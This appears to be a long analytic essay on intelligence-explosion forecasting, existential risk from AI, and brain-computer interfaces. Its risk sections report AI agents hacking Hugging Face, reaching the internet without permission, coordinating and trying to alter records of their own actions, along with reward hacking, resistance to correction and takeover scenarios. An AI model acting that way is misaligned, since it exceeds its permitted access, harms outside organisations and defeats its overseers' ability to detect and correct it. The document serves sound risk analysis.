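Hanson does expect very rapid change. In 2008 he pointed to a few earlier transitions to faster growth, including the arrival of humans, farming and industry. He estimated that the next transition would take a few years at most, and that the world economy would then take between a week and a month to double. In a series of blog posts that year, he and Yudkowsky argued mainly about whether one project could suddenly get far ahead of everyone else.

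They also disagreed about evidence. Yudkowsky thought the great accelerations in history came from changes to the process of improvement itself, such as sex in evolution and science in human culture. Hanson replied that the arrivals of humans, farming and industry had raised growth rates by similar amounts, although Yudkowsky's theory seemed to predict that the arrival of humans would matter far more. He also did not think writing had caused farming, since few people could write and what they wrote did little for agriculture. Yudkowsky answered that population and output are poor measures of how fast designs improve. For example, a new kind of wolf might hunt better but need more food, and so be less numerous than the old kind.

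Hanson replied that a theory with no useful connection to the historical record needs other data to support it. That is fair, since Yudkowsky gave a mechanism for a jump but no way to estimate its size. Yudkowsky's complaint about Hanson's method is also fair. Kurzweil compares the singularity with past progress in computing, Hanson compares it with economic transitions, and one online commenter compared it with beliefs in a coming new world, which have "a 0% success rate". Historical comparisons can't settle the question while people disagree this much about which ones to use.

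Christiano (2018) relies less on history in *Takeoff speeds*. He argues that a slightly worse version of something is usually easier to make, so somebody will build a slightly worse AGI first. That system would itself transform the world, and the change would have begun before its successor arrived. Yudkowsky objects that a system with 95% of the necessary parts may have far less than 95% of the effect. He says that no cryptocurrency developed a year before Bitcoin with nearly all of its ideas handled a tenth as many transactions.

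Heavy investment strengthens Christiano's argument, because companies have good reason to release each intermediate model they can earn money from. AI has followed his pattern so far, with chatbots, coding assistants and research agents arriving before anything that could do AI research alone. This record is weaker evidence about the last step to full automation, because that step would remove the final human bottleneck.

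### Jumps in the history of technology

AI Impacts examined 38 trends in about 21 areas of technology. It found 88 discontinuities, or jumps equal to at least ten years of progress at the previous rate, and 39 of them were large. Most came from sparse or noisy data, though, and only 14, produced by ten events, were both large and robust.

| Event | Measure | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power by weight | about 7,000 |
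| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second working cable, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of tallest structure | over 1,000 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| *Great Eastern* | Ship size | about 400 |
| Non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | 351 |
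| Paris Gun, First World War | Altitude reached | 227 |
| YBa₂Cu₃O₇ superconductor, 1987 | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 |
| George Washington Bridge | Longest span | over 100 |

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, had at least one large, robust jump. AI Impacts chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so 32% is closer to an upper limit than to an estimate for technology in general. Such jumps made up about 1.4% of new data points but 14% of total progress. Grace concluded that they were more common than she had thought. Hanson is right that they are unusual, but on these figures a forecaster can't ignore them.

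Nuclear weapons are the clearest case of a jump. Over about a thousand years, the best explosives had gone from roughly half as powerful as TNT to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. They relied on newly discovered physics and a reaction that needs a critical mass of material. The United States spent the equivalent of $23 billion on them soon after scientists realised they were possible.

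The transatlantic flight was a different kind of jump, because planes had been getting faster and flying further for years but couldn't set a transatlantic speed record until one could cross the ocean. The Wright brothers' 1903 plane would have been only about six years ahead of the trend in ship speeds if it had had the range. The first plane to cross without stopping, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the fastest liner. Somebody could have predicted the jump by tracking the speed and range of planes, but not by tracking Atlantic crossings alone.

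Jumps were also more common in secondary features of a product, such as the size of a ship, than in measures close to its main purpose. Product features averaged 4.6 jumps per trend, compared with 0.7 for all other measures. This supports Christiano's view that people make steadier progress on whatever they are directly trying to improve. Fifteen trends had a sharp change in their growth rate, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. A jump is therefore a reason to expect faster progress afterwards, though Grace describes this as a quick observation that needs checking.

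Only two of the trends concerned AI, and neither contained a ten-year discontinuity. Chess programs improved so smoothly that a result four years ahead of trend stands out. AlexNet, the 2012 neural network that convinced many researchers to adopt deep learning, was only a few years ahead of earlier image-recognition systems. The competition had just two years of earlier results to compare it with.

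### The dispute over emergent abilities

Language models later seemed to provide better examples. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Jason Wei and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it but smaller ones lack it, so nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. Small versions of GPT-3, for instance, scored close to zero on three-digit addition, but scores rose sharply once the model was large enough.

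Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the sharp rise often came from the scoring. If an answer is ten tokens long and earns a point only when every token is right, a model that gets each token right half the time scores about 0.1%. At 80% per token it scores about 11%, and at 95% about 60%. The model's skill improves steadily, but its score stays near zero and then rises sharply. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit, many of the jumps became smooth curves. They also made image models appear to gain abilities suddenly by choosing a harsh scoring rule.

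The dispute matters much less now as a question about small language models, but both sides were partly right. A model's ability can grow smoothly while its usefulness jumps, because an almost correct sum is often useless. Wei and colleagues also measured change across model sizes rather than over time. Even if the curve is smooth, a company that trains a model ten times as large as its last can cross the steep part in one release.

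### Testing the definition on 2025 and 2026

Benchmark indices show no jump equal to ten years of progress. Anthropic's models had been gaining about 15 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Even if a single release had delivered a whole year of the company's recent gains, it would be less than a year ahead of that earlier trend. The data fit a shift to faster progress, perhaps with a small jump when Mythos was released.

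OpenAI's pretraining loss comes closer to a jump. If the whole fall in the nine months after February 2026 had come in one step, it would have put the loss four to five years ahead of the earlier trend. If the fall came from a backlog of ideas and underused chips, it is a modest example of Yudkowsky's unused compute.

Ten years is a very demanding threshold in such a fast-moving field, however. A ten-year discontinuity on the Epoch index would require a release to score about 150 points above the previous best, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are only 20 points apart. A jump of two or three years would be minor for bridges or ships, but in AI it could separate a model that helps researchers from one that replaces them.

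Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best forecasting bots by only 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The gap was about as small in spring 2026 but had been 20 points a year earlier. Progress was rapid, but there are too few measurements to show whether it was gradual or came in one step. Drawing level with people attracts attention and can look like a jump, even if the bots are improving no faster than before.

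AI's most dramatic results are in mathematics, but the data there are the least suitable for measuring jumps. AI solved its first Millennium Prize problem in September 2026, but AI Impacts' method excludes first appearances like this one. There is also no agreed scale of difficulty for calculating the size of a jump. AI systems did have weaker successes before they began to solve famous open problems, reaching the silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024 and the gold-medal standard in 2025.

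A simple model shows how smooth improvement could produce such a sudden run of results. If a proof needs 500 correct steps and a system gets each one right 99% of the time, it succeeds on fewer than 1% of attempts. At 99.9% per step, it succeeds on about 61%. Real systems can check their work and try again, but the same effect would bring many long proofs within reach at about the same time. Part of the leap on the Navier-Stokes problem also came from the number of agents OpenAI used rather than from a more able model. The mathematical results are therefore more like the transatlantic flight than the atomic bomb, in that fast, fairly steady progress crossed a threshold people cared about.

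Outsiders may still see jumps where developers see steady progress, because outsiders see only the models that companies release. If a company's best model improves steadily but the public gets a new one twice a year, each release contains six months of progress. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* warns that self-improvement could make these jumps larger. If research sped up fivefold and the release schedule stayed the same, each release would contain what used to be two and a half years of progress.

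## Whether an intelligence explosion could end in existential catastrophe

Rapid progress would not harm anyone by itself. An argument that an intelligence explosion could end in existential catastrophe also has to explain what the new systems would do and why people couldn't stop them. The usual version has four premises:

1. An intelligence explosion would produce AI systems that people can't match.
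2. Some of these systems would pursue aims that people would reject.
3. Progress would be so fast that people had too little time to notice and correct this.
4. The systems could then block any later correction, so the loss might be permanent.

Moderate disagreements about each of the four premises can compound into a large disagreement about the conclusion. Someone who thinks each premise is 80% likely, given the ones before it, gets a 41% chance of catastrophe after an intelligence explosion, while someone who puts each at 50% gets 6%.

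Premise 2 doesn't require AI to be conscious or hostile. Developers train a system by rewarding behaviour that scores well, and they can't reliably read its aims from its billions of adjustable numbers. The system may learn to satisfy whatever grades it instead of doing what its developers wanted, and the difference may stay hidden until the system can do something the grader won't see. A system can also achieve almost any long-term aim more easily if it has more resources and isn't switched off, so even one with a trivial aim could have reason to resist correction. Bostrom called this instrumental convergence.

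That reasoning applies only to systems that plan towards long-term aims, and training may not produce such systems. El Louadi points out that current models flatter their users and agree with them too readily, which looks more like excessive deference than the pursuit of power. But developers didn't want flattery; models learned it because people reward answers they like, so it is a mild example of the problem premise 2 describes. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil disagreed about how well future AIs would treat people, and about how much it matters that today's AIs mostly seem nice.

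Premise 4 depends on when people lose the ability to change course, which could be well before anyone dies. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) distinguishes a "point of no return", after which human decisions no longer affect the outcome, from a visible takeover and from extinction. People might pass that point without noticing.

### When AI obeys a small group

AI could also contribute to a catastrophe while doing what its owners tell it to. A dictator needs soldiers, officials and police, and any of them can refuse an order. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, argue that automating key state functions would reduce the number of people whose cooperation someone needs to seize or keep power. People with secret access to the best systems could use them to persuade important decision-makers. A state could turn a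 modest lead in military research into a decisive one, and its rivals might attack first to prevent that.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists AI-enabled autocracies among the developments that would be hard to reverse. Human dictators eventually die, and their subordinates may turn against them, but an AI security force wouldn't age and might never defect. A permanent regime of this kind would be an existential catastrophe, as in Greaves's example of a worldwide oppressive government.

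More obedient AI is less likely to take over, but it can make it easier for people to seize power. As one safeguard, Chan and colleagues suggest requiring AI systems to follow the law, so that an official couldn't use them to carry out an illegal order. That would help only as long as the people in power couldn't retrain the systems or rewrite the law.

### How speed adds danger

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord gives several reasons why recursive self-improvement might be extremely dangerous. One is that it would probably speed up AI capabilities more than safety research, deliberation inside companies or society's ability to respond.

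Suppose a company builds a new generation of AI every twelve months. It needs eight months to find and fix a serious flaw, five for analysis and three for watching how the system behaves in real use, so it can fix each generation before the next one arrives. Now suppose AI makes both the building and the analysis ten times as fast. A new generation arrives about every five weeks, but each fix still takes three and a half months, because watching the system in real use still takes three. By the time the company has fixed the first generation, two more have arrived and a third is nearly due.

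Recursive self-improvement would also give one misaligned system a chance to corrupt all its successors. An AI that produces the next model's training data and grades that model's answers can pass on its own aims. Larger jumps between releases would remove the chance to learn from harm done by moderately powerful systems. The leader's advantage would grow too. If progress became ten times as fast, a rival three months behind would lag by the equivalent of thirty months at today's pace.

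Ord suggests that these dangers might justify limits on how much capabilities can rise each month, compulsory pauses at certain levels, or bans on some forms of self-improvement. But regulators would need to know when to apply them. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, warns that an explosion may be hard to detect or rule out in advance. Experts start from different assumptions about how AI research works, so new data may not settle their disagreements.

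### The September 2026 paper

According to Stan, Chan and colleagues, a group of 22 that includes Hinton, Bengio, Pachocki and Clark, wrote in a personal capacity. They say that there is a coherent path to an intelligence explosion, that the existing evidence is consistent with it, and that the stakes justify preparing now, but they don't say that an explosion is certain.

Part of their evidence is how quickly companies are automating research. Anthropic reported that the share of its research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Some tentative extrapolations suggest that AI will be able to do research projects lasting several months by mid-2028. The paper also reports current weaknesses, such as GPT-6 failing some debugging tasks that experienced OpenAI researchers can finish in hours or days.

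To estimate the size of an automated workforce, Chan and colleagues divide the text a company's chips can generate by the text needed for a day of research. OpenAI can generate about $10^{13}$ tokens a day, and a model used about 500,000 on tasks that take a person up to eight hours:

$$\frac{10^{13}}{5 \times 10^{5}} = 2 \times 10^{7}.$$

This would equal 20 million researchers. Allowing for a tenfold error either way gives 2 million to 200 million. The calculation assumes that expert-level AI would cost no more to run than today's systems and that no chips would be used to serve OpenAI's customers. Even a hundredth of the lowest figure would be 20,000 researchers, more than the thousands that leading companies employ now.

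They then estimate how fast progress could accelerate once AI did all the research. With the central values for $\lambda$ and $\beta$ given earlier, each doubling of software quality takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress becomes ten times as fast after about 17 months. But these values are very uncertain, and the calculation ignores shortages of compute and data. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on compute mixed and say they have no direct evidence on how much long training runs would slow progress.

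The paper describes three dangers: AI could advance faster than society can adapt, people could lose control of it, and it could undermine checks on power. This part of the paper is less quantitative, explaining how each could happen but not estimating how likely it is. It is therefore a better reason to take the risk seriously than to adopt any particular level of alarm.

Chan and colleagues base their proposals on how little outsiders can see of AI companies' research. Companies would report how much of their research AI does, how fast capabilities are improving and how they divide their spending between staff, experiments and AI labour. Independent auditors could work inside the companies. Governments would prepare ways to pause particular research jobs in data centres, check compliance with international agreements and require developers to run some automated research on isolated networks.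 They would also write emergency plans and fund defences against biological attacks. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that officials could abuse these powers, for example by slowing every company except a favoured one.

### What the incidents of 2026 show

Chan and colleagues' main example of lost control is an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had given about 1,200 agents cybersecurity tests to complete separately. The agents improvised a message board, reached the internet without permission, broke into Hugging Face to get private information and tried to alter the records of their own actions. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the attack as a hack lasting several days. According to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026),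 about 700 agents coordinated to pursue goals that none could have achieved alone.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four similar failures on a smaller scale, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Evaluators had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet.

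A sceptic can reply that these were mistakes and don't suggest that the models wanted lasting power or could have kept it. The agents' task was to hack, and Anthropic had removed its usual cybersecurity safeguards for the tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames poor operational security, motivated reasoning by the models and their willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task.

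The argument for catastrophe doesn't depend on a system having ambition, though. A system that harms outsiders to complete a task is already pursuing an aim people would reject, and a more capable system could do more damage for the same reason. Tampering with records is the most worrying part of the Hugging Face case, because it makes errors harder to find. The incidents are good evidence that some current systems ignore limits that get in the way of a task. They are weak evidence about whether a superintelligent system would try to take over, and provide little evidence about whether it would succeed.

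The incidents also show how slowly people can notice a problem. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records and found three cases, roughly one in 47,000. That search missed a set of records containing a fourth case, from January 2026, which the company didn't find until August. At ten times today's pace, almost six years of progress would happen in those seven months. A later search of about 481 million records found nothing else as serious, which is reassuring about today's models. But a low rate can still produce many incidents in a very large workforce. At the first search's rate, two million agents each doing one run a day would produce more than forty incidents daily. Ordinary research should have a lower rate than hacking tests without safeguards, but nobody knows how much lower.

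### Could faster safety research keep up?

AI could speed up safety research too. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems have already produced better solutions to one AI safety problem than human experts have. If safety and capabilities research accelerated equally, having less time wouldn't necessarily make AI less safe.

This reply works best where researchers can check the answers. They can measure whether a new training method raises a test score, but they have no equally clear test of whether a system much cleverer than they are is honest. A misaligned system could also sabotage the safety research it is given. In an interview recorded in June 2026 and summarised by Tom Reed, Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution, said that AI companies' plans might work, but that the companies lacked compelling evidence that the plans would survive the move from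 human-level to superhuman AI. Automated safety research probably lowers the risk, but developers should finish the easily checked part before AI surpasses human level.

Physical limits could slow a takeover. Chan and colleagues accept that even superhuman AI would have to wait for experiments, supply chains and regulators. AI also depends on people to run power stations and make chips, so a system that killed people early on would probably destroy itself.

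But physical limits also slow defences. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus copies and spreads itself, while someone has to manufacture and administer each dose of vaccine. An AI could also gain power through computer networks and human helpers before it had any factories. Physical limits therefore make sudden extinction less plausible, but they protect less against a loss of control that begins online, and the extra time they provide helps only if people use it.

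### Do warnings of extinction distort policy?

Other critics object to the attention the argument gets. In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold but poorly supported claims and little discussion of infrastructure, politics or the power of large technology companies. They argue that this speculation gets in the way of regulating the harms AI already causes. El Louadi adds that warnings of extinction help dominant companies present themselves as the only credible guardians of safety, which could protect them from antitrust and privacy rules.

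The criticism of the literature is partly right. Some of the papers that Bareis and colleagues reviewed tie the danger to machine consciousness, though the four premises don't require it. But their search ended in September 2024, so the review doesn't cover the incidents of 2026. It also left out the reports and blog posts where, they acknowledge, much of the debate takes place.

Whether the warnings distort policy depends on what people ask governments to do. A law aimed only at hypothetical future systems could take time away from present problems. Outside audits and reporting requirements, however, would also help regulators deal with the concentration of power that concerns El Louadi. His complaint would be supported if the rules were so expensive that only the largest companies could comply.

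### An explosion without catastrophe, and a catastrophe without an explosion

An intelligence explosion and an existential catastrophe could each happen without the other. Suppose AI takes over AI research and progress becomes ten times as fast for two years, then levels off. Systems become superhuman at mathematics and cybersecurity long before they can run an economy, which gives people time to strengthen their computer networks. Auditors find a misaligned system, and its developers stop and retrain it before it helps to build a successor. Several countries have comparable systems, so none can dominate the others. The explosion brings cures for diseases and a good deal of disruption, but no permanent loss. In this case premise 1 is true but premise 3 is false. The training pause that Stan reported at OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack shows that a company can stop after a warning, though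 this would be harder in the middle of a race.

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI gradually replaces human labour and thought, that need disappears, and votes and consumer choices may lose their influence too. These changes reinforce each other. For example, companies that depend less on workers can use their wealth to influence politics, and governments that depend less on voters can allow it.

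Kulveit and colleagues think that people could permanently lose their influence over the future without any AI rebelling or improving itself quickly. Each company might hand decisions to AI because its competitors did, even if most people would rather that none of them had. Permanently losing that influence would be an existential catastrophe even if everyone survived.

A slow loss of human power would leave time for voters to tax AI companies, redistribute the income or keep certain decisions for people. That makes it easier to prevent than a sudden takeover, but only if voters act while they still have power. States with large oil revenues are a partial precedent, because they depend less on taxing their citizens and can more easily ignore them. Some of these states still provide well for their people, so lost bargaining power doesn't always lead to bad treatment. Slowing AI progress would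 reduce the dangers of an intelligence explosion, but it would only postpone a gradual loss of power unless institutions also changed.

### Christiano's warning

Christiano argued in 2018 that AI would improve gradually, but he now thinks a takeover could come very soon. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), an interview from November 16, he put the risk of an AI takeover within a year nearer to 10% than 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers go ahead at full speed. He also saw perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. If a takeover in that period requires superintelligence, his two full-speed figures imply a more than 30% chance that superintelligence would take over if it arrived.

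His main short-term worry is that AI companies are automating their own research. *Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) summarises his scenario as a much larger version of the Hugging Face attack. In this scenario, a group of AI agents inside a company gains control of it and copies itself outside. Billions of copies then take over the internet's infrastructure and overthrow the US government.

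The warning depends partly on the judgement that automated research will soon produce superintelligence. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that Christiano pointed to METR's findings at Anthropic and to hundreds of recent mathematical results. These are good evidence of rapid progress, but METR's study did not establish that the feedback can sustain itself, so a one-in-three chance within a year goes well beyond the data. The warning also depends on the judgement that people don't yet know how to control such a system. Christiano thinks that no single current approach has better than even odds of working, and that developers are relying on AI to find a solution during the explosion.

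He also thinks weak security would make it hard to slow down later. If a company stopped because its models had become dangerous, an adversary could steal the models or the methods and continue. He said "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got into systems at OpenAI and Anthropic. He therefore wants AI companies to stop improving their training algorithms now, until they have fixed their security. He expects that to take at least several months and possibly a year.

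Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and on its safety committee, but he said he was speaking as a private citizen and admitted that few people share his view. His argument for better security is stronger than his forecast, because it would still hold if superintelligence were five years away. But better security would also help whoever is ahead keep their lead, making it easier for a small group to take power. Companies that secure their models therefore need outside auditors who can see how those models are used.

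## Ways of joining humans and machines, and how far each has come

Some people hope to keep up with AI by merging with it. The proposed methods differ in how much of a person's thinking would move into the machine. People use external tools, such as AI assistants, through their eyes, ears and fingers. Brain-computer interfaces read signals directly from the brain, and some also write signals into it. Gradual replacement would swap brain tissue for artificial parts. Whole brain emulation would run all of a person's thinking on a computer.

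Emerj's *How Will We Reach the Singularity* reports an older survey of 32 researchers, most of them in AI. About 19% expected the singularity to come from people merging with machines, but only one, Robin Hanson, expected it to come from brain emulation.

### Where fusion begins

Fusion requires a person and a machine to work as one system, which neither constant use nor surgery guarantees. A man who wears AI glasses all day and consults the assistant about everything still receives its answers as speech or text, interprets them as he would a friend's advice, and can decide they are wrong.

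Some philosophers would count the assistant as part of his mind anyway. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who looks things up in a notebook as automatically as other people remember them. They argued that the notebook is part of his memory. By the same reasoning, an assistant would be part of its user's mind if the user trusted it as automatically as Otto trusts his notebook.

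A cochlear implant is hard to classify because it sends signals directly into the nervous system but supplies only sound, and the brain still does the thinking. A surgeon threads about 20 electrodes into the inner ear. A processor splits sound into frequency bands, and each electrode stimulates the nerve fibres for one band.

One workable definition is that fusion begins when a machine does part of a person's thinking and exchanges signals with the brain in both directions, without the person having to read, listen, speak or type. The glasses don't meet this definition because everything passes through the senses, and the cochlear implant doesn't because it does no thinking. As of December 2026, nobody clearly meets it. The definition excludes people who let an assistant make most of their decisions, although they may have handed over more of their thinking than anyone with an implant.

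### How an implant reads the brain

A neuron signals by firing, producing a voltage spike that lasts about a thousandth of a second. An electrode very close to a neuron can pick up its individual spikes, while one further away records the combined signals of many neurons. The implant amplifies these signals and sends them to a computer, where a program called a decoder works out what the person is trying to do.

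To train the decoder, researchers ask the person to attempt a known movement, such as pushing a cursor to the right, and record which neurons fire more. The simplest decoder is a weighted sum:

$$v_t = Wx_t + b.$$

Here $x_t$ lists the number of spikes on each electrode in a short window of time, $v_t$ is the cursor's velocity, and training sets the weights $W$ and the offset $b$. Suppose a neuron fires 30 times a second when the person tries to move right and 10 times a second when they try to move left. In a twentieth of a second, it averages 1.5 spikes for right and 0.5 for left, too few to tell the two apart reliably. Developers want more electrodes because a hundred such neurons would produce about 150 spikes for right and 50 for left in the same time, which is an obvious difference.

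Most speech decoders detect attempted movements of the lips, tongue and larynx. Many times a second, a neural network estimates the probability that the person is trying to make each of the roughly 40 basic sounds of English. A language model then picks the most plausible sentence. Because the implant reads attempts to speak, it can't access opinions or memories that the person isn't trying to express. The language model can substitute a likely word for the one the person meant.

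### Implants in late 2026

Neuralink, which Elon Musk founded in 2016, has the largest of the current trials described here. Vance's *The Merge* describes its first operation on a person, Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed from the neck down. In January 2024, a surgeon removed a circle of Arbaugh's skull, and a robot sewed 64 fine threads carrying 1,024 electrodes into his motor cortex, the area that controls movement. He can now move a cursor by thinking about it. Some threads pulled out of his brain within weeks, but Neuralink recovered the lost performance by changing its software.

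More than 30 people have taken part in Neuralink's trials, and in November 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed the company to begin a pivotal trial, Silverman reports in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*. A pivotal trial is a late-stage study meant to show whether a device is safe and effective enough to sell. Neuralink still has no permission to sell the implant.

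Synchron's Stentrode is a mesh tube with 16 electrodes that a surgeon passes up the jugular vein to a blood vessel beside the motor cortex, without opening the skull. In June, Tech Times' *Synchron Brain Implant Targets 2026 Pivotal Trial for First FDA-Approved BCI* (2026) described the company's plans for a pivotal trial this year. But on November 12, Synchron paused enrollment in its trial of the second-generation device because of a problem with the lead that connects the electrodes to the electronics, according to Huxiu's *Synchron因第二代Stentrode引线性能问题暂停美澳加多中心临床试验患者入组* (2026). The company had found no safety hazard, and the FDA had not ordered the pause.

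Ten people received the first-generation Stentrode, and at least one has used it for more than five years. The usable signal covered frequencies up to about 233 hertz on average and stayed stable for a year. Single spikes are too brief to show up at such low frequencies, so the device detects the combined activity of many neurons. This signal is enough for simple commands but probably not for fluent speech.

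Academic groups have led the work on speech. In 2023 Francis Willett and colleagues decoded 62 words a minute from a woman with ALS, a disease that destroys the neurons controlling the muscles, but about a quarter of the words were wrong. Sean Metzger and colleagues reached 78 words a minute that year with 253 electrodes on the surface of the brain, at a similar error rate. In 2024 Nicholas Card and colleagues reported 97.5% accuracy for Casey Harrell, who also has ALS and has 256 electrodes in his brain. He spoke at about 32 words a minute, compared with about 160 in ordinary conversation.

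Harrell can now talk for twelve hours at a stretch, according to Space Daily's *A brain-computer interface has, for the first time, restored fluent everyday speech* (2026). Moran (2026), in *Brain implants are beginning to move from science fiction into clinical trials*, writes that home systems are approaching the speed of natural conversation. Companies are also reporting progress. Paradromics announced in September that the first person with its Connexus implant had chosen her own words in real time and talked to her grandchildren by phone. Neuralink has turned imagined speech into audible words, although Myle, in *Neuralink's Brain Implant Turned Imagined Speech Into Audible Words*, notes that peer-reviewed data are still to come.

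These results are life-changing for people who can't speak. Healthy people gain nothing from them yet, and might not gain much even from a perfect speech decoder. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimate in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* that people type, talk and play games at about 10 bits of information a second. If the speed of thought sets that limit, a device that bypasses the mouth and fingers won't raise it.

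Nobody knows how well the implants will last over decades. Paradromics reports more than four years of stable recording, but in a study of two sheep. *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces* (Tu, 2026) finds that participant groups are small and sometimes overlap, and that long-term follow-up is incomplete. Tu declines to call any type of implant generally safe.

### Writing into the brain

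Existing devices can stimulate the brain to produce sensations or alter its activity. Doctors have long treated Parkinson's disease by stimulating deep brain areas. In 2021 Sharlene Flesher and colleagues described a paralysed man who controlled a robotic arm through an implant. When the researchers also stimulated the touch area of his brain each time the robotic hand gripped something, his typical time for a task fell from about 21 seconds to 10. Eduardo Fernández and colleagues put 96 electrodes into the visual cortex of a blind woman, who saw points of light and could recognise some letters. Neuralink's *Clinical Trials* page lists a vision trial as upcoming.

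Alexander reports in *Brain-computer interfaces are here but long road ahead* that a stroke patient controlled a computer with an implant made by Cortec, and that the implant also stimulated the patient's brain to help recovery. This is two-way communication, but the stimulation was a treatment and carried no message from the computer.

Sensations are the easiest thing to write into the brain because researchers know roughly where to stimulate. Neighbouring points in the visual cortex correspond to neighbouring points in the field of view, so stimulating one produces a spot of light in a predictable place. No similar map exists for ideas. An electrode also excites many neurons at once, including ones that would not normally fire together. An AI would still have to use words or pictures to communicate something complicated to an implant user.

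### Companies that want a merger

Merge Labs states the ambition most openly. It has raised $252 million from OpenAI and others, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, co-founded it in a personal capacity. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) gives the lab's long-term mission as "bridging biological and artificial intelligence". In *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take*, another co-founder, Alex Blania, told Core Memory that such a device is as important as AGI because it would make AI meaningful to people.

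Merge wants to reach far more of the brain than electrodes can. Aleph, a company with a similar aim, says in *Ultrasound imaging of the brain* (2026) that 1,000 electrodes capture at most 0.001% of the brain. This estimate is generous, since each electrode would have to pick up about 860 neurons to reach that share. If each picks up only one, the share is one neuron in 86 million.

Merge plans to use ultrasound, which travels centimetres into the brain and can distinguish details about a tenth of a millimetre across. A cube of human cortex that wide contains roughly 16 neurons, so ultrasound alone can't follow them individually. Existing methods also detect blood flow, which responds to neural activity with a delay. Merge therefore hopes to add proteins to neurons to make their activity easier to detect. TechInformed's *OpenAI backs Merge Labs in 250m seed round led by Sam Altman* quotes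 Merge's aim to "avoid implants into brain tissue".

The proteins would probably require gene therapy, and Core Memory reports that no current gene therapy spreads widely enough through the brain. Merge will begin with patients, and Blania expects the work to take many years. Investors take a merger seriously enough to fund it, but the main components don't exist yet.

Others expect faster results. Kurzweil has become an adviser to Subsense, a start-up that plans to deliver nanoparticles through the nose, as Oreskovic (2026) reports in *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup*. Bashkansky (2026), in *Why I'm leaving OpenAI to build telepathy*, predicts that within a couple of years people will mainly talk to AI by thinking. Her new employer, Conduit, is training models to turn signals recorded outside the head into text. Sensors outside the skull are safe enough for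 millions of people to try, so they are the quickest route to a consumer product. But the skull blurs electrical signals, and Bashkansky's prediction is weak evidence that more training data will overcome this, because she has just joined the company.

### Gradual replacement

Chalmers describes the usual version of gradual replacement in his 2010 article. A tiny device attaches itself to a neuron, learns to reproduce its behaviour and then takes its place. Other devices do the same until the whole brain is artificial. Replacing all 86 billion neurons would take about 2,700 years at one a second, or about a day at a million a second.

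No such device exists. The closest experiment is probably one that Theodore Berger and colleagues reported in 2011. In rats, they used a drug to disrupt part of the hippocampus, a brain region that forms memories. They then used a computer model to predict the signals the region would normally have produced, and delivered them through electrodes. The rats recovered much of their performance on a memory task. The experiment involved only one well-studied circuit and one task.

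### Whole brain emulation

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes emulation from simulation. A language model trained on someone's diary might imitate the writer well, but if asked about a childhood event the diary leaves out, it would probably invent an answer. An emulation would reproduce the brain processes that produced the diary, so it would either have the memory or lack it.

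In a 2008 roadmap, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom wrote that emulating a brain would require scanning it in enough detail, translating the scan into a working model, and building computers able to run that model. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) attributes to them an estimate of about a 50% chance of success by 2064, depending on which details of the brain matter.

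Scanning destroys the brain. Technicians preserve it chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph them with electron microscopes. Software traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which.

| Brain | Neurons | How many times more a human has | Connectome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | about 300 | 290 million | complete |
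| Zebrafish larva | about 100,000 | 860,000 | imaged, reconstruction under way |
| Adult fruit fly | about 140,000 | 610,000 | complete |
| Mouse | about 70 million | 1,200 | about 0.2% of the brain |
| Human | about 86 billion | – | about 0.00007% of the brain |

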